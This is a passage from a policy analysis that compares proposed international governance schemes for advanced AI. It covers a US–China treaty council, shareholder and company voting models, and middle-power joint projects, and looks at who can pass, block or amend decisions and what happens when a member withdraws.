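| Inspection of a suspected site | Either can veto it | May ask for one, but must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council orders one |
| Amendments | Adopt them together, for everybody | May recommend them |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice, and the leaver gives up its large AI chip clusters | The same |

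Other members get some rights, none of which includes a vote. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to the Council. Members also help choose the inspectors who visit their territory, and they can attend a review conference every three years. They may use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against anyone close to building superintelligence, although the Council judges afterwards whether the action was justified.

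Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no agreement would work without both powers, and that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster as the technology changes. They expect the two powers to add other states with particular leverage, and leave the choice to negotiation.

Consensus works better here than in a body that has to run a project, because if the two powers disagree, the proposed change fails and the ban stays in force. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A state that mainly fears an American or Chinese superintelligence would gain real protection, because neither power could relax the limits alone.

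Other members would have no protection if Washington and Beijing agreed to amend the treaty to allow a joint project of their own while keeping the limits for everyone else. Either power can also veto an inspection of its own sites, which France or India cannot do. Other members would have to trust that the two powers, each of which runs its own checks, were suspicious enough of each other to expose any cheating.

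The rules on withdrawal are the strictest in any of these plans, and the least certain to work against a great power. A state that leaves has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chip-making equipment, and can still be attacked if it then tries to build superintelligence. If the United States or China left, only the other could enforce these rules. If the United States left before the Council had added members, China would be the only member and could presumably amend the treaty alone.

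### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken small steps in this direction. Axios reported that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) contrasts Trump's account of that meeting, which mentioned "joint guardrails" without details, with China's, which said AI should stay under human control. Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

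The talks make a two-power council somewhat easier to imagine, since the two governments were willing to discuss AI without other countries present. But a channel for incidents has no votes, inspectors or limits to enforce, so although it might prevent a misunderstanding, it would not show whether the two could agree on how large a model either may train.

A deadlock today also has the opposite effect to one under the treaty, because there are no joint limits and both powers carry on when they fail to agree. Consensus would begin to protect other states only after the first strict agreement, which is the hardest one to reach. Until then, those states have to work out from differing accounts what the two leaders settled. Even the weak rights in Scher and colleagues' draft would improve on that.

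### Votes for shareholders and for companies

Two other proposals give votes to private parties. Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies, probably American, and open their shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments. He suggests capping the holdings of any one foreign country and its citizens at perhaps 20%. States would have influence as shareholders, as regulators of their own markets and as hosts of some of the data centres.

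His main argument is that property is safer than a treaty. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to work together on atomic energy, including after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. But the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Wealthy and influential Americans would also own shares, so they would have a reason to oppose a seizure.

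Shares would not necessarily give foreigners much control. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1% of the company in top-class shares and everyone else held lowest-class shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the rest of the world, or 91% of the total. A country that owned 20% of the company would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be spread widely, but the founders of a successful company would have little reason to give theirs up.

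Even without shares, the American government could forbid the company to release a product or sell it abroad. Bostrom sees an advantage in this, because a dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the government. For a foreign state, it means a second American veto. The export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut foreign users off at once without taking anyone's shares. Property law protects a shareholder's money better than its access to the technology, and a government that fears domination cares more about access.

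Bostrom mainly compares shareholding with an AGI project owned by the American state, which would give foreigners neither votes nor profits. He estimates that shareholding would be slightly more equal worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for the national project (0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything). That is a fair argument against nationalisation, but shareholding offers little to poor countries, and Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

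The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, designed a standards body in which companies vote directly. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a body built on the G20 that would write standards for national regulators to adopt voluntarily. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies, to keep the public interest ahead of private ones. Each state would have at least one vote, and its total would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts. A company qualifies if it uses more than a set amount of computing power.

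In a hypothetical case, the United States hosts 20 qualifying companies, China hosts 10, five other states host two each, and 13 states host none and have one vote each. The American government has 20 of the 53 state votes, or 25% of all votes in the body. If companies' votes are equal, American companies add another 17%. Together they have 42%, enough to block a proposal under a two-thirds rule, though SCSP does not propose a threshold.

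The formula counts a country's companies twice, once through its government and once through their own votes. It also favors having many companies over having large ones, so a government could gain votes by helping several small developers across the threshold, and would lose a vote if two of its companies merged. But because the standards are voluntary, an outvoted state risks less than under any of the other plans. Pressure to comply would come from reviews by other regulators and from investors who avoided countries with poor marks.

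### Projects without the United States

A group of middle powers could avoid an American majority by leaving the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The case for such a project, as the University of Oxford summarises it, is that no mid-sized economy can afford a leading model alone, but more than 80% of top AI researchers come from these countries.

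Days after the American order against Anthropic, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what a shared AI project would take. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for roughly three million advanced chips and their data centres. Other states could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full votes, so that decisions stayed quick.

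Leicht pays more attention to members leaving than to voting, because he expects Washington to tempt them away with investment or exemptions from export controls. Members could not take back most of the money, staff and equipment they committed, and a state that left early would lose its share of the company. This would bind members far more than a promise, but it also makes the choice of voting rule more important, since an outvoted member could leave only by giving up its share and most of what it had contributed. The EU's economy is several times larger than those of Canada and Australia together, so if votes followed contributions and the EU voted as a bloc, it would control every decision.

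*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known European plan. The project would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners in the EU's research programme such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives, and two expert boards would check the work. A lower tier of membership could admit more countries without giving them the most sensitive technology.

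The recommended legal form is a Joint Undertaking under EU law, like EuroHPC. If the new body also copied EuroHPC's voting rules, the European Commission could block decisions but not pass them alone. However, the EU could amend the founding regulation without the consent of Britain, Switzerland or Canada. These countries would have to rely on separate agreements with the EU, or on the right to leave, for protection.

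A proposal in the Taipei Times (2025) would make votes less important. Its "Airbus for AI" would train open models that anyone could use for free, so a member that lost a vote could still use them, just as CERN's members can use the laboratory's results. This would not work for a model too dangerous to publish.

These projects may be too small. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts more than $700 billion in capital investment by five American companies in 2026, and argues that no coalition of middle powers could match that. Leicht's budget comes to about $125 billion a year. He replies that much of the American money pays for serving billions of users, which a research project would not need to do at first. He was once sceptical of such projects, and acknowledges that some readers will take his figures as proof that the idea cannot work.

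### The four tests

The leading power in the table is the United States, except for the treaty, which has two leading powers, and the last two rows, where it is the EU.

| Plan | Pass a decision alone? | Block one alone? | Change the rules? | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes for ordinary decisions. No for major ones, unless the treaty drops the founder count | Yes, always | Only with five other founders, or possibly alone under the draft treaty | No exit clause. Allies have half the equipment, the kill switches and most of the key |
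| Treaty against superintelligence | No | Yes, either power | Only together, but then without anyone else | It must give up its large chip clusters, but only the other power could make it |
| Open global investment | Not as a shareholder | Yes, by law | Yes, by passing a law, though it may owe compensation | It cannot leave as the host. If it seized the company, owners could sue |
| FAIRR | Not with less than half the votes | Depends on the threshold | Not specified | Other states keep their own rules, but the standards lose much of their effect |
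| CERN for AI, with EuroHPC's votes | No | Yes | Yes, through EU law | The project would lose most of its members and money |
| Leicht's middle-power project | Yes, if votes follow money and the EU votes as a bloc | Yes, on the same conditions | Depends on the founding agreement | It would forfeit its share, but the project could hardly continue |

In almost every plan, the leading power can block decisions, by vote or by law. The plans differ much more in what it can do without its partners' consent. The treaty lets no single power do anything new on its own, while Intelsat for AGI lets the leading power run the project.

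### Is a majority the price of American participation?

Forethought defends the 52% by comparing it with the likely alternative, in which the United States or its companies build AGI alone and allies have no votes. A plan that gives allies a say on about nine vital questions is better than that, and a plan that gave them more might never happen. Forethought also expects that allies would need little pressure to win such a modest request. They could agree on terms among themselves first, then remind Washington that it needs Dutch machines, Japanese and Korean suppliers, and foreign researchers.

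But the allies would give up much of their leverage by joining. Forethought expects them to promise the project priority access to advanced chips and to help keep such chips from countries not bound by its rules. Once the Netherlands had made these commitments, any threat to stop cooperating would be a threat to break the agreement. New Zealand, which has no such leverage and no advanced AI programme, would lose far less.

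The timing is also worse than it was for Intelsat's members, who accepted an American majority in 1964 partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Forethought's arrangement is also temporary, but the permanent one could come as late as five years after AGI, when the project might have a technological lead that nobody could challenge. *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project would become, in effect, a world government. If it did, the member with a majority on ordinary questions would have far more power than COMSAT had over satellites. Forethought's draft also does not specify what happens if the talks on a permanent arrangement fail.

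States might join even if they are not reassured. In the earlier example, a state gained 2 from fair treatment, lost 6 from exploitation and got zero from staying out, so it could accept a risk of exploitation of up to 25%. If staying out instead means facing an American AGI with no say in it, and that is worth −4, joining is better as long as 2(1 − *r*) − 6*r* is above −4, which allows a risk of up to 75%. But a state that joined on these terms would have good reason to hold back its best researchers or keep a secret programme of its own, and the project depends on its members doing neither.

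The dispute over the American majority may matter less than it seems. If the American share of the votes fell from 52% to 49%, the United States would need one small partner to pass an ordinary decision and could nearly always find one. Even at 40%, it could probably win a majority with allies that rely on it for defence. The requirement that six founders agree is much harder to get around, because the United States has to persuade five other governments whatever its share of the votes.

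Allies would therefore gain more from lengthening the list of major decisions than from arguing about the 52%. The obvious additions are approving training runs, dividing computing time and using new models inside the project. Each addition would give any four founders another veto, but it would also slow the project down, which Forethought fears could let competitors catch up. A fixed formula for computing time, like EuroHPC's, would avoid some of that delay.

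It is unclear whether the United States would accept even the present list. The White House rejected centralised international control of AI in 2025, and Forethought offers its plan mainly for a crisis in which political opinion changes suddenly. In such a crisis, the allies would have very little time to notice that the founder count was missing from a draft treaty.
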